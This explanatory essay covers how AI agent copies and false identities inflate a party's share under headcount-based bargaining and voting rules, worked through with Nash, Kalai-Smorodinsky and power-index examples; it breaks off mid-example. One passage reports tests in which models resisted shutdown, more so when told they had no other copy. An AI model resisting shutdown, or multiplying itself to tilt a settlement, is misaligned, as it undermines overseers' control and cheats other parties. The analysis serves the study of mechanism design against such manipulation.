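# Agent copying and false identities in bargaining that counts heads

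## Counting heads when agents can be copied

Some rules for bargaining and joint decisions give every participant an equal vote, veto or share. Applying such a rule requires counting the participants, and AI agents (software systems that carry out tasks and make decisions for someone with little supervision) make that count unreliable. An operator can start a second instance of an agent in moments, or register one agent under two names. Suppose three parties have won a $120 prize, to be divided equally among all registered claimants. Each expects $40. If one party then registers two agents as separate claimants, the prize is split into four shares of $30. That party collects $60 and the other two get $10 less each, although the extra agent has added nothing to the prize.

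A *headcount rule* gives each head the same vote, veto or share. A *head* is anything the rule counts as one participant, regardless of who or what is behind it. In the example, the number of heads rises from three to four, while the number of parties with an interest in the money stays at three. An agent's *principal* is the person or organisation it acts for. A *bloc* is a group of heads that act as one, either because one party controls them or because they share that party's aims. A bloc need not involve any dishonesty. For example, ten delegates who openly vote on one government's instructions are a bloc.

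What a party will accept depends on its *disagreement payoff*, which is what it gets if the talks fail. Fearon's *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995) gives a small example. Two states can share $100 if they agree on a split. If they go to war instead, each pays $20 and has an even chance of winning the whole $100. War is therefore worth $30 to each on average (half of $100, less $20), and neither will accept less than that in a deal. Any split that gives the first state more than $30 and less than $70 leaves both better off than war. This set of splits, which every party prefers to its disagreement payoff, is the *bargaining range*. It is $40 wide, which equals the two states' combined cost of fighting. The size of each state's delegation does not affect this calculation. Head counts can affect the outcome through the rule the parties use to choose a split within the range or to decide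 whether they have agreed.

### Votes, vetoes and equal shares

*False-Name Manipulations in Weighted Voting Games* (Aziz, Bachrach and colleagues, 2014) uses a standard model of voting in which each player has a weight, and a coalition (any set of players) wins if its weights add up to at least a fixed quota. Under majority rule by heads, every weight is one and the quota is just over half the number of heads. With nine heads, the quota is five, so someone who controls three of them needs to persuade only two more.

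Majority rule becomes unanimity when the quota equals the total weight. Every head is then a veto player, meaning that no coalition can win without it. Most bargaining theory starts from this rule. As Kıbrıs (2008) explains in *Cooperative Game Theoretical Approaches to Negotiation and Group Decision*, a settlement needs everyone's consent, and any negotiator can bring about the disagreement outcome by refusing. A head with almost nothing at stake can therefore block a settlement that is worth a great deal to the rest. But a party with one veto can already block any settlement, so it is not obvious why it would want a second.

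Equal division uses the count most directly, as a divisor. Each head receives an equal share of the sum, as with the $120 prize, without having to win a vote or threaten to refuse.

### The Nash bargaining solution

When the parties must all consent, the bargaining range usually contains many possible settlements, and some further principle has to pick one. The best-known principle comes from Nash (1950), in *The Bargaining Problem*, who treated the case of two bargainers. The *Nash bargaining solution* is the agreement that maximises the product of the parties' gains over their disagreement payoffs. Write *x* for what a party gets under the agreement and *d* for its disagreement payoff. For *n* parties, the solution maximises

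(x₁ − d₁) × (x₂ − d₂) × … × (xₙ − dₙ)

among the agreements that leave nobody worse off than disagreement would.

Suppose that two firms can earn $100 together, and that without a deal the first would earn $30 and the second $10. If the first firm gets x, the product of the two firms' gains is (x − 30)(90 − x), which is largest at x = 60. The first firm then gets $60 and the second $40, so each is $30 better off than without a deal. An even split would give gains of $20 and $40, with a product of 800 instead of 900. Nash showed that the two gains are equal whenever money measures value for both bargainers and they can pay each other.

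Nash derived the product from four conditions that look fairly mild. The bargainers do not pass up a deal that both would prefer. Removing options they would not have chosen does not change the outcome. The units used to measure each party's satisfaction do not affect it either. Finally, bargainers in interchangeable positions gain equally, a condition that Nash read as equality of bargaining skill. As Kıbrıs sets out, dropping this symmetry condition allows a family of weighted solutions, in which each party's gain is raised to an exponent that represents its bargaining power. The exponents add up to one, so in the symmetric solution each of the *n* parties has an exponent of 1/*n*.

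The number of bargainers enters through that fraction. The symmetric solution gives every bargainer the same weight in the product, so it closely resembles a headcount rule even when the resulting shares are unequal. The theory takes the list of bargainers as an input and has no step for checking whether two of them belong to the same party.

### Copies and false identities

One party can put a second name on that list in two ways. It can make a *copy*, a further running instance of its agent that starts with the same aims, or it can use a *false identity*, an extra login under which the same agent takes part. Unlike a false identity, a copy is a second agent, so the two can do different work at the same time, gather different memories and come into conflict.

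In *How to Count AIs*, Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026) imagine a household agent that starts seventeen copies of itself to repair a slow internet connection, and they ask whether the house now contains one agent or eighteen. How much a copy shares with its original depends on what the operator duplicates, which may be only the model's weights (the numbers fixed in training), or also its instructions, or the entire conversation so far. Even perfect duplicates can have conflicting aims, because some goals are what philosophers call indexical, meaning that they count as achieved only if the agent itself achieves them. A climber who wants to stand on Kilimanjaro is not satisfied when a friend does. Two copies that both want their principal to receive as much as possible will stay allies, but if each wants to be the one who closes the deal, they are rivals from the start.

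It is uncertain which of these describes present systems. Arbel and colleagues cite tests by Palisade Research, a group that studies risky behaviour in AI models. Models that already resisted shutdown resisted more when told in their prompt that the computer held the only copy of them. This suggests that some models treat the survival of a copy as partly their own. But it is weak evidence about how copies would bargain with each other, since an agent might care whether its copies keep running and still compete with them over money.

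The difference between a copy and a false identity may not matter on the day of a vote, since two copies with the same aim will cast the same two votes as one agent using two names. It matters more over time because a copy, unlike a false identity, can change its mind and vote against the party that made it. The difference also affects how a fair rule should treat extra heads, since ignoring a false identity excludes nobody, but ignoring a copy that has developed its own interests may exclude a real participant.

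Counting agents also matters for penalties. Arbel and colleagues illustrate this with identical twins, Anna and Betty, in a town where Anna gets the blame for whatever either of them does. If Betty does not care about her sister, punishing Anna will never deter Betty, and the law has to treat them as two people. But if both are content as long as either one gets what she wants, the law has to treat them as one, because Anna will happily confess to Betty's misdeeds and sign her savings over to Betty before a court can seize them. They conclude that a legal count of agents has to follow the structure of the agents' goals. Their subject is liability, but the test also applies fairly well to bargaining, where what a bloc can do depends much more on whether its members want the same thing than on how many processes are running.

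### What a rule can see

A rule cannot apply that test directly, because its inputs are names and the messages sent under them, not goals. Computer scientists ran into this difficulty in peer-to-peer networks, where many computers with different owners store files or run calculations together without a central operator. Giving the same job to several machines protects such a network only if the machines have different owners. Douceur's *The Sybil Attack* (2002) distinguished the *entity*, the actual participant, from the *identity*, the name it presents to others, and called the forging of multiple identities a Sybil attack. The paper proved that, without a trusted authority to vouch that each identity belongs to a different entity, a Sybil attack is always possible except under conditions that no large network could meet.

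Douceur considers the alternatives to an authority. One is to set every identity a task that uses up resources, such as a computational puzzle, on the theory that a single machine cannot do the work of two. But a participant with ten times the minimum computing power can pass as ten identities. And if the tests do not all take place at once, the same machine can take them one after another under as many identities as it likes. Another is to let accepted identities vouch for new ones. Once an attacker has enough accepted identities to meet the required number of vouchers, it can admit any number of others. Douceur was writing about false identities. Copies make the resource test weaker still, since a copy on its own hardware would pass it honestly and could be just as much a part of its maker's bloc as a false identity.

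Looking for agents that behave alike is not a safe way to find copies either. Bara (2026), in *Epistemic Sybil Resistance*, studies systems that pool reports from many AI agents and shows that identical reports can come from one repeated source or from several independent ones, so no method that looks only at the reports can tell in general. One experiment tested a filter meant to merge duplicate reports. Changing how the reports expressed their content moved the filter's average count of distinct groups by about 1.4, while a fourfold change in the true number of underlying sources moved it by 0.04, which is not statistically distinguishable from zero. These reports were evidence about a fact, not offers or ballots, but anyone who tried to spot copies by the wording of their proposals would face the same problem, because an operator can tell its agents to phrase things differently and two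 unrelated parties may want the same terms.

### False names in auctions

Economists and computer scientists approached extra identities differently, asking when a participant would profit from them. In *The Effect of False-name Bids in Combinatorial Auctions*, Yokoo, Sakurai and Matsubara (2002) studied auctions that sell several goods at once and let people bid on combinations, extending conference work they had begun publishing in 1999. In the auction they examined, each winner pays the loss that its presence causes the other bidders. If each bidder uses only one name, honest bidding is the best strategy under this rule.

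Their example has two goods. One bidder values each good at 7 and the pair at 14. A rival wants only the pair, which it values at 12. If the first bidder uses one name, it wins both goods and pays 12, the value that the rival loses. If it uses two names, one for each good, it still wins both, but each name pays 5. That is the 12 the rival would get if that name were absent, minus the 7 the other name gets when it is present. The seller therefore receives 10 instead of 12.

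A rule is *false-name-proof* if nobody ever gains by using extra identities. Yokoo and colleagues proved that no auction of this kind can be false-name-proof and also always place the goods where they are worth most. They treated false-name bidding as a restricted form of collusion, but much easier to carry out than other forms, because a second e-mail address costs almost nothing and the bidder doesn't have to find or trust an accomplice. Later research went beyond auctions. Conitzer and Yokoo (2010), in *Using Mechanism Design to Prevent False-Name Manipulations*, also discuss rating systems and elections.

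### Why counting people was easier

Human institutions could mostly do without this theory. It takes a long time to raise a person, and nobody can set a new person's aims in advance. People are also easy to tell apart because each has one body and can be in only one place at a time, so a clerk with a list of names can count them almost correctly.

The exceptions tend to involve organisations. Aziz and colleagues mention a political party that splits in two before an election. Its supporters would probably divide between the new parties, which together would have about the same weight as the old one. In a body that gave each party one vote regardless of size, the split would double its voting strength. Companies are easier to multiply than parties. Arbel and colleagues note that many American states let people form a limited liability company without disclosing who owns it, so the problem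 predates AI wherever each company counts as one head.

Software agents can be created quickly. *Deliberative Curation* (2026), which proposes a protocol for knowledge bases that many agents maintain together, puts the marginal cost of creating an agent identity near zero and notes that an adversary can use a program to create thousands of them. A working copy needs computing power to run, but an identity that only has to vote, refuse or claim a share needs very little.

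Whether agents are also hard to tell apart depends on who runs the venue. They have no bodies to count, and a single conversation with a language model may move between chips in several data centres. An organisation that owns every agent in a system can number them, and a group of firms can agree on a common register. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026), in *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a study for the Australian government, locate the problem in open environments, where agents meet on public infrastructure and no party may have the standing to issue identities to all of them. They warn that an agent with many identities can distort any process there that uses the number of agents as a signal. On Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, security researchers could establish only about 17,000 human principals behind more than 1.5 million agents. Some of those people may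 have had good reasons to run many agents, but a rule that gave each agent one vote could not have separated them from people who did not.

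## How a party gains under unanimity by becoming several

Under unanimity, a party with one head can already block any settlement, but the Nash bargaining solution gives it a larger share if it takes part as several. Suppose two parties, A and B, can divide a prize of 1 and get nothing if they fail to agree. If each is one head and A's share is x, the solution maximises x(1 − x), so each party gets half.

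Now let A take part as *k* heads, all of which want A to receive as much as possible. Each of these heads gains x from a settlement, so x enters the product k times, and the solution maximises

xᵏ(1 − x)

Raising x a little increases this product as long as k(1 − x) is greater than x, and reduces it after that. The maximum is therefore at the point where the two are equal:

x = k/(k + 1)

A gets 1/2 of the prize with one head, 2/3 with two, 3/4 with three and 9/10 with nine. B still has its veto and the prize is no larger, but B's share falls to 1/(k + 1) when A has k heads.

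A gets the same total if its heads keep separate accounts and divide its share between them. The k + 1 claimants are then in identical positions, so the solution gives each of them 1/(k + 1), and A's k heads together receive k/(k + 1).

*Modeling evidential cooperation in large worlds* (Treutlein, 2023) describes a property of the Nash solution that Lensberg identified in 1988 and that helps to explain this result. If some bargainers keep what the solution gave them and the others renegotiate over the rest, the solution gives those others the same payoffs as before. Suppose A has two heads, and each of them and B holds a third of the prize. If one of A's heads keeps its third, the other head and B have two-thirds to divide, and they split it evenly. The same is true if the other head keeps its third, so B gets as much as each of A's heads and half as much as A as a whole.

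If A has k heads and each of the other N − 1 parties has one, A gets k/(k + N − 1). In a group of ten, a second head nearly doubles A's share, from 10% to about 18%, whereas with only two parties it raised A's share by a third. Each of the other nine parties loses less than one percentage point, so none of them has much reason to investigate. Conversely, parties that combine into one head can lose by it. *Almost-Nash Sequential Bargaining* (2023) mentions this result as the joint-bargaining paradox, also called the Harsanyi paradox.

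If the parties have something to fall back on, extra heads change only how the gains from agreement are divided. The two firms in the earlier example can earn $100 together, or $30 and $10 without a deal. With one head each, they get $60 and $40. If the first firm bargains as two, it gets two-thirds of the $60 gain instead of half, and the settlement becomes $70 and $30. More heads would bring its share closer to $90, but the second firm would never get less than the $10 it can earn without a deal.

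### Heads as bargaining power

Economists often want to describe bargaining between parties of unequal strength. Britz, Herings and Predtetchinski (2010), in *Non-cooperative Support for the Asymmetric Nash Bargaining Solution*, give the example of wage talks between a firm and a union. *Rational Bargaining* (2026) treats symmetry as a requirement of fairness but relaxes it for applications in which individuals differ in bargaining power. Economists usually model such differences with the weighted Nash solution, which has unequal exponents. Anbarci and Sun credit Harsanyi and Selten with proposing it in 1972.

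Kalai (1977), in *Nonsymmetric Nash solutions and replications of 2-person bargaining*, proved that the weighted solutions are exactly the ones that arise from the symmetric solution when the players are replicated. To see one direction, suppose A has two heads and B has one. The symmetric solution then maximises x²(1 − x). Taking the cube root does not change where this is largest, so the same x maximises x^(2/3)(1 − x)^(1/3), which is the weighted solution that gives A a bargaining weight of 2/3.

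Weights can also be converted into heads. Weights of 0.6 and 0.4, for example, correspond to three heads against two. When the weights are not ratios of whole numbers, no finite number of heads matches them exactly, but larger numbers of heads can come arbitrarily close. Thomson and Lensberg (1989), in their chapter *Invariance under Replication and Juxtaposition*, describe the weighted solutions as equivalent to replications or to limits of replications. Vazirani (2009), in *2-Player Nash and Nonsymmetric Bargaining Games*, uses whole-number weights throughout and calls a player's weight its "clout". A player with a clout of three gets what three copies of that player would get in a symmetric game.

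Under the Nash solution, then, extra heads give a party more bargaining power. Suppose a firm has a weight of 3/4 in its wage talks because it can wait much longer than the union. A firm without that advantage would get the same contract by taking part as three heads. Extra heads can also make up for caution. A cautious party, for whom each extra dollar matters less than the one before, does worse under the Nash solution. If A's satisfaction is the square root of its share and B's is simply its share, A gets 1/3. With a second head for A, the product becomes x(1 − x) again and A gets 1/2, as if it were not cautious.

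A party can't easily become more patient or more tolerant of risk, but registering another agent may cost it almost nothing. Each additional agent increases the party's share by less than the one before. Against an opponent with one agent, a party needs nine agents to get 90% of the prize and ninety-nine to get 99%.

### A solution that ignores some copies

Kalai and Smorodinsky (1975), in *Other Solutions to Nash's Bargaining Problem*, proposed an alternative to the Nash solution for two bargainers, based on a different set of four conditions. It starts from the most that each party could gain over its disagreement payoff in any agreement that leaves neither worse off than disagreement would. The parties then settle on the agreement that gives each the same fraction of its maximum gain and makes that fraction as large as possible.

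Suppose a client offers A and B $120 worth of work, and neither gets anything unless they agree on how to divide it. A could do all of it, but B has time for only $60 worth. Under the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution, each gets two-thirds of its maximum, which is $80 for A and $40 for B. The Nash solution would give them $60 each, because B's limit allows an even split.

If A takes part as two heads, the outcome depends on how the heads' payoffs are related. They may have a *shared payoff*, meaning that each head counts everything A receives as its own gain. Each head's maximum is then $120, and B's is still $60. At two-thirds of each maximum, A's heads both count the same $80, and B gets $40. This is the same split as when A has one head, and adding more heads would not change it.

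Alternatively, A's heads may have a *divided payoff*, where each counts only the money in its own account. Each could still receive the whole $120 if the others received nothing, so the three maximums are $120, $120 and $60. These total $300, but only $120 is available, so each claimant gets 40% of its maximum. A's heads get $48 each, or $96 together, and B gets $24.

| How A takes part | Nash solution | Kalai-Smorodinsky solution |
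|---|---|---|
| One head | A $60, B $60 | A $80, B $40 |
| Two heads, shared payoff | A $80, B $40 | A $80, B $40 |
| Two heads, divided payoff | A $80, B $40 | A $96, B $24 |

Kalai's theorem concerns replicas with a shared payoff. Thomson and Lensberg note that Kalai had already observed that these replicas do not affect the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution. According to a review of William Thomson's *Replication invariance of bargaining solutions* (1986), he considered such replicas suitable only for state-controlled economies, because elsewhere they restrict agents' behaviour too much. He showed that replicas do affect the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution if a player can divide its payoff among its agents in any way it likes. In *Replication invariance on NTU games* (2001), Calvo Ramón, García and Zarzuelo extended both kinds of replica, which they call non-conflictual and conflictual, to a wider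 class of games.

Thomson's version seems closer to what a party with several AI agents could do. Two copies may care only about their principal's total, which is a shared payoff. But the principal can register them as unrelated claimants with separate accounts, which earns it $16 in the example above. The venue could prevent this only if it knew that both accounts belonged to the same principal, and then it could treat them as one head and would not need a special solution.

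The Kalai-Smorodinsky solution is more useful when the agents are negotiating over something common to everyone, such as a technical standard they must all follow. Nobody can divide a standard between two accounts, and A's extra heads have no effect as long as they report the same preferences as A.

The solution can also leave gains unclaimed when there are more than two bargainers. Roth showed this in *An Impossibility Result Concerning n-Person Bargaining Games*, and also showed that no solution can always avoid such waste and keep all of this one's other properties. Suppose two parties can divide $100 and a third will receive a separate bonus of up to $100 if they agree. Each of the three has a maximum of $100. The first two can get at most $50 each on equal terms, so the third also has to stop at $50, even though the rest of its bonus would cost the others nothing. A group that adopted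 this solution to discourage copying might have to accept such losses.

### The redundant veto

An obvious objection is that A can already refuse any settlement, so an extra party that wants the same things can block nothing new. B would be in the same position as before, with no reason to accept a third of the prize when it could have had half.

In *Veto Players and Institutional Analysis*, Tsebelis (2000) counts the veto players in a political system and then removes the redundant ones under what he calls the absorption rule. Suppose three parties have vetoes, one at each end of a line of policies and one between them. The middle party's veto makes no difference, because any change that both outer parties prefer to the status quo will also suit the middle one.

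A copy with the same aims as its original is an extreme case, because the two hold exactly the same position. Tsebelis gives a similar example from France, where the president's power to refuse government ordinances makes no difference if the president belongs to the parliamentary majority, but a big difference otherwise. If American parties were uniform and disciplined, he adds, a party that controlled the House, the Senate and the presidency would count as one veto player, not three. On this view, A remains one veto player however many heads it has.

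The objection is right that extra heads with the same aims block nothing new, so they do not shrink the bargaining range, as the example of the two firms showed. But Tsebelis was asking how easily a political system can change its policies, not how the parties to a change divide the benefits. A's gain must come from how one settlement is selected from the range, and the number of heads can affect that selection in several ways.

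The number of heads affects the Nash solution through the symmetry condition. Suppose a group has agreed to let a program calculate the Nash solution from a list of participants. The program gives every name on the list an equal exponent, whether or not that name adds a new veto. If A's heads had to share one exponent, A would be back at one half. Treutlein has a related reservation about symmetry. It can require equal treatment of two players even when one contributes much more to the total, and he thinks the size of the contributions should matter for fairness. An extra head that contributes nothing is the clearest case. Symmetry is plausible for people who join the bargaining separately, but it loses most of its appeal when one of them can add names to the list.

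#### Extra turns to propose

A second source of gain, independent of anyone's idea of fairness, is having more turns to propose. In many models of bargaining, the parties take turns proposing a division until everyone accepts one. Britz and colleagues study a general version in which each rejection carries some risk that the talks break down for good. They prove that as this risk becomes very small, the outcome approaches the weighted Nash solution, with each player's weight equal to its long-run share of the turns to propose. Their result assumes stationary strategies, meaning that what players offer and accept does not depend on the history of the talks. A fixed rotation gives every player the same weight.

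Suppose the venue draws the next proposer at random from the list of heads, and a rejection has a 10% chance of ending the talks. If A and B have one head each, each expects half the prize before the draw. A responder who refuses an offer therefore expects 90% of one half, or 45% of the prize. The proposer offers that much and keeps 55%.

If A has two heads, A proposes two-thirds of the time. B can then expect only a third of the prize before each draw, so by refusing an offer it would get 90% of a third, or 30%. When A proposes, it offers B 30% and keeps 70%. When B proposes, it has to offer A 60%, which is 90% of two-thirds, and keeps 40%. On average, A gets two-thirds. B can still veto any offer, but its veto is worth less because the next offer will probably come from A again.

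This seems to be the best answer to the objection, because A gains even if B knows that both heads belong to A. Turns to propose are valuable enough for bargainers to compete for them. Yildirim (2006), in *Proposal power and majority rule in multilateral bargaining with costly recognition*, analyses a model in which agents spend effort to become the proposer, and finds that under unanimity two agents with the same marginal costs propose equally often, however patient each is. Where the venue allocates turns by head, a party can get more of them by registering another agent. If it allocates turns by party, this source of gain disappears.

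#### Customs of equal sharing

The number of participants can also matter because people are used to dividing things equally. Tatur (2024), in *On bargaining norms as solutions to cost–minimization problems*, asks which outcomes a society could most easily sustain as a norm when its members can depart from the norm at some cost. The answer can be the Nash solution, the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution or an equal split of the money, depending on what people are assumed to be able to do. Where the norm is an equal split among participants, a party gets another share for each participant it adds.

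Some evidence suggests that people fall back on equal shares when bargaining gets complicated. *Strategic Complexity Promotes Egalitarianism in Legislative Bargaining* (2025) compared games of one, two and three rounds in a laboratory experiment. The first proposer's share fell with each additional round and the outcomes moved towards equality, even though players could in theory have reduced each longer game to a single round by working backwards. This is only suggestive for AI agents, which may find working backwards easier than people do. Still, a negotiation with many heads is complicated, so a party that adds heads may make an equal split more likely as well as increase its share of that split.

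#### When extra heads do not help

The objection can be entirely correct if nothing in the procedure depends on the number of players. Rasmusen (2020) proposed a model in which each player chooses how tough to be, and toughness makes a breakdown more likely. If *n* similar players each decide for themselves, each ends up with 1/n. Because the result assumes independent decisions, it doesn't establish that one party would gain by posing as several players.

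A second head does not always help a party. Suppose that the players divide the prize in proportion to their toughness, and that the probability of breakdown is their total toughness divided by 12. If A and B have one head each, the best choice for both is a toughness of 3. The talks then fail half the time, so each party gets a quarter of the prize on average. If A has two heads, each of which cares only about its own payoff, all three heads choose a toughness of about 2.7, and the talks fail two-thirds of the time. A's heads collect two-thirds of the prize when there is a deal, but A's average falls to 22%. If A coordinated its heads, it would choose the same total toughness for them as for a single head, and would again get a quarter.

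An extra veto sometimes does block something new. A copy that has developed its own aims may refuse a settlement that its maker wants. Even heads with identical aims can strengthen a veto if each can commit itself in advance to rejecting certain offers. *Commitment and Conflict in Multilateral Bargaining* (Miettinen and Vanberg, 2023) models players who can announce before each round that they will reject anything below a certain share. Each announcement becomes binding with a given probability. Suppose the probability is one half and the announcements bind independently. A party with one head then has an even chance of being committed to its demand. If it has three heads and all of them announce that they will reject any deal that gives the party less than 60%, the chance that at least one is bound is seven in eight. This makes the demand more credible, but it is also risky, because the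 other side may have committed itself to an incompatible demand. Miettinen and Vanberg find that under unanimity an efficient outcome is possible only if commitments are likely enough to bind and there are few enough players.

### When the other side can refuse to count

In an informal negotiation, B can respond to A's extra heads by offering half the prize to A's side and leaving the heads to divide it among themselves. If A refuses, it loses as much as it would have with one head. This works only if B knows which heads belong to A and no procedure allocates shares or turns by head.

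B may also be able to avoid the procedure. Tsebelis describes how President Mitterrand refused to sign ordinances that a right-wing majority wanted to pass. The majority then introduced the same measures in parliament as ordinary laws, which did not need his signature. Similarly, B could leave a platform on which A has registered several agents and contract directly with A's principal.

B is in a weaker position if the platform is the only place where the parties can make a deal. Suppose that the platform's software pays an equal share to each registered claimant, and that A has registered twice. B's share falls from a half to a third, but if B refuses the deal it gets nothing. B therefore does better to accept, unless it expects to meet A again or can persuade the platform to change the count. In larger groups, the other parties would also have to agree on which heads to treat as one, which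 may be difficult if each has lost only a little and some have extra heads of their own.

A party can gain as much by refusing to recognise other parties' heads as by creating extra heads of its own. Suppose three unrelated parties are about to divide $120 equally. If one convinces the other two that they should count as a single party, it gets $60 instead of $40, and they get $30 each. A party dividing $120 with one other party would gain the same $20 by registering twice. A venue therefore cannot treat one party's refusal to recognise another's heads as evidence that those heads are copies.

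## How copies change majority votes and coalitions

A party with many heads can use its extra votes in place of other parties' votes when a majority decides, and so leave some of those parties out of the settlement, whereas under unanimity it still needs everyone else's consent. The value of an extra head under majority rule depends on which losing coalitions it turns into winning ones.

A *power index* measures how often a voter's support decides whether a coalition wins. The best-known one comes from Shapley and Shubik (1954), in *A Method for Evaluating the Distribution of Power in a Committee System*. In their model, parties join a coalition one at a time, in random order, and the party whose votes bring the total up to the winning threshold is *pivotal*. A party's Shapley-Shubik index is the fraction of all possible orders in which it is pivotal, so the indices of all the parties add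 up to one. In *Some Ambiguities in the Notion of Power*, Riker (1964) describes the index as a participant's chance of being the last member added to a minimal winning coalition, which is an attractive position because the others cannot win without that member.

### Five parties, one of which makes copies

Suppose five parties, A to E, have one vote each and a proposal needs three votes. If the parties join a coalition one at a time, the third to join is pivotal because its vote completes the majority. Each party comes third in a fifth of the possible orders, so each has a Shapley-Shubik index of 1/5.

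Now A registers two copies that always vote with it. There are seven heads, a majority is four, and A's three votes join the coalition together. If A joins first, the total is three, which is one short. A is pivotal if it joins second (raising the total from one to four), third (from two to five) or fourth (from three to six). If it joins last, the other four parties already have a majority. A is therefore pivotal in three of the five positions and has an index of 3/5, while the others have 1/10 each. A can win with any one partner, and the other parties can beat it only if all four unite.

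| A's heads | Majority | Outside votes A needs | Other parties needed to win without A | A's share of heads | A's index |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 of 5 | 2 | any three | 1/5 | 1/5 |
| 2 | 4 of 6 | 2 | all four | 2/6 | 2/5 |
| 3 | 4 of 7 | 1 | all four | 3/7 | 3/5 |
| 4 | 5 of 8 | 1 | cannot win | 4/8 | 4/5 |
| 5 | 5 of 9 | 0 | cannot win | 5/9 | 1 |

A's index is its number of heads divided by the number of *parties*, which stays at five, while its share of heads is divided by the total number of heads, which grows with every copy. The same formula works whenever one party has several votes but not a majority, and each of the others has one vote. A shareholder with 400 of a company's 1,000 shares, facing 600 people with one share each, has an index of 400/601, or about two-thirds.

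A's second head doubles its index, even though it does not reduce the number of outside votes A needs. The index rises because any three of the other parties could previously win without A, and they now need all four.

Some of A's gain comes from having more votes and some from casting them together. If A's three heads voted independently, each would have an index of 1/7, for a total of 3/7 (about 43%). Voting as a bloc raises the total to 60%.

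Registering extra heads creates new votes, whereas Aziz and colleagues study parties that split a fixed number of votes between several names. Splitting can lower a party's index. For example, if three parties have two votes each and a proposal needs five of the six, each party has an index of 1/3. If one party splits into two names with one vote each, its combined index falls to 1/6. Splitting in two can at best double a party's index. A faces no such limit, because every head it registers adds a new vote, and five heads raise its index fivefold.

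### Moving and fixed thresholds

The table applies to a venue that recalculates the majority threshold whenever a voter joins. If A adds two voters, the threshold rises by one, so A gets only one vote closer to a majority.

Requiring a higher fraction of votes means A needs more heads to pass a proposal alone but fewer to block one. If a proposal needs two-thirds of all heads, A must have eight heads out of twelve to pass one by itself, compared with five out of nine under simple majority. But A can veto proposals with three heads, because a proposal then needs five votes out of seven and the other parties have only four. Under simple majority, A would need four heads for a veto. A group worried about being outvoted by copies might require a supermajority, but this would let a party gain a veto with fewer copies.

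If the threshold is a fixed number, A keeps the full value of each new vote. Suppose the five parties share an account that pays out on any three signatures from registered agents. With three heads, A can pay itself the whole balance. But B, C and D can still do the same together, because they still need only three signatures. A's index is 3/5 and stays there if it adds more heads, since any three of the others can also win without it. The index is not very informative here because the outcome depends on who signs first. A party whose software can register two agents and sign three times within a second has an obvious advantage.

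### Bargaining with a random proposer

A power index doesn't predict who gets what, because it treats every order of joining as equally likely. In practice, a party looking for votes would go to whoever asks for the least in return. Baron and Ferejohn developed the standard model of this kind of bargaining in *Bargaining in Legislatures* (1989). One member, chosen at random, proposes a division, and everyone votes on it. If a majority accepts, the division is final. Otherwise, a proposer is drawn at random again.

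Squintani, in *Models of Elections*, sets out the solution for *n* members with equal chances of proposing, where *n* is odd and delay reduces the value of the prize to a fraction δ each round. A member will accept any offer at least as good as what it expects from waiting, which is δ/n. The proposer buys just enough votes at that price, (n − 1)/2 of them, and keeps

1 − δ(n − 1)/(2n)

With five parties and no cost of delay (δ = 1), the proposer gives two others a fifth of the prize each, keeps three-fifths, and leaves the remaining two with nothing. Before the proposer is drawn, each party expects a fifth.

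If A has three heads and the venue draws the proposer from the list of heads, A proposes three-sevenths of the time instead of a fifth, and it has to win only one outside vote instead of two.

When B proposes, it needs three more votes, which it can get either from A's bloc or from C, D and E. If A asked for more than those three together, no proposer would include A, and its expected share would be too low to justify the demand. If A asked for less, every other proposer would choose A, and A's expected share would rise. The only stable share for A is therefore three times that of a single party, so A expects 3/7 of the prize and each of the others expects 1/7. When A proposes, it gives 1/7 to one other party for its vote and keeps 6/7. When another party proposes, it includes A a quarter of the time.

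Snyder, Ting and Ansolabehere (2001) generalise this argument in *Legislative Bargaining Under Weighted Voting*. Because votes are substitutes, a party with *k* votes should usually expect the same share as *k* one-vote parties combined. In one of their examples, a party with three votes faces four parties with one vote each, which is the same voting game as A's. The large party's expected share is 3/7, or 0.429, while its Shapley-Shubik index is 0.600.

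In their model, however, each party has the same chance of proposing, regardless of its votes. A would then propose only a fifth of the time, but other proposers would include it three-quarters of the time instead of a quarter, and its expected share would still be 3/7. Under unanimity, drawing the proposer by party removes the gain from extra turns, but under majority rule A's extra votes are valuable even without extra turns, because other proposers want them to help form a majority.

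The proportional result has an exception. If many parties have large blocs, the smallest parties can expect a larger share of the benefits than of the votes, because each is as likely as a large party to propose. In the original European Community, Luxembourg had one of the 17 votes in the Council of Ministers, and a measure needed 12. Luxembourg's vote could decide the result only if the other members cast exactly 11 votes in favor, which was impossible because each of them had an even number of votes. Its power index was therefore zero, but Snyder and colleagues calculate that it would still expect about 5% of the benefits if it sometimes got to propose. Similarly, an extra identity might be worth registering even if its vote never changes the result, because it could get turns to propose.

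Some real-world evidence supports proportional shares. Snyder and colleagues cite studies of coalition governments in which the parties' shares of cabinet posts were roughly proportional to their seats. They describe this as broadly consistent with their model rather than a direct test of it. The model also allows large differences after the draw. According to *Legislative Bargaining under Weighted Voting* (2005), the published version of the paper, the party that forms the coalition gets a disproportionate share.

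#### The fourth head

A's share is proportional to its votes only if the other parties have an alternative to those votes. If A has four of the eight heads, the others have four votes, one short of a majority, so nothing can pass without A. Snyder and colleagues' calculated examples for small legislatures leave out games like this one, in which a coalition can block a proposal but can't pass one.

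With four heads, A still needs one partner, but it can choose any of four others, none of whom can get anything by joining the other three. If delay doesn't shrink the prize, they compete until one accepts a share of zero, and A expects the entire prize. If each round of delay shrinks the prize by 10% and the venue draws each proposer at random from all the heads, A expects about 89%. The fourth head is therefore worth far more to A than the second or third, which raise its expected share from 20% to 33% and then 43%. The fourth head also makes it more valuable for A's heads to bargain as a bloc. Three heads that bargained separately and gave A their winnings would collect 3/7 of the prize on average, the same as a bloc of three, but four would collect only half, less than a bloc of four.

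All these figures assume that the parties' strategies do not depend on what happened in earlier rounds. Without that assumption, the model predicts very little. Squintani shows that with five or more equal members who are patient enough, any division can be an equilibrium, because members can threaten to exclude a proposer who departs from it. For five members, this requires the prize to keep more than seven-eighths of its value each round. The proof does not cover a party with several heads, but it suggests that a group might be able to sustain a custom of giving A a single share. But once A has three heads, enforcing that custom against A's votes takes all four of the others.

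### How copying breaks a coalition

Suppose the five parties have $120 to divide by majority vote, and B, C and D agree to take $40 each. They have three of the five votes, so their agreement would pass. Before the vote, A registers two more heads. A majority now requires four of seven votes, so the agreement fails even though B, C and D still support it.

They can bring in E, which reduces their shares to $30 each if all four divide the money equally. But A can now offer one of them, say B, $50 and keep $70, and that proposal has four votes.

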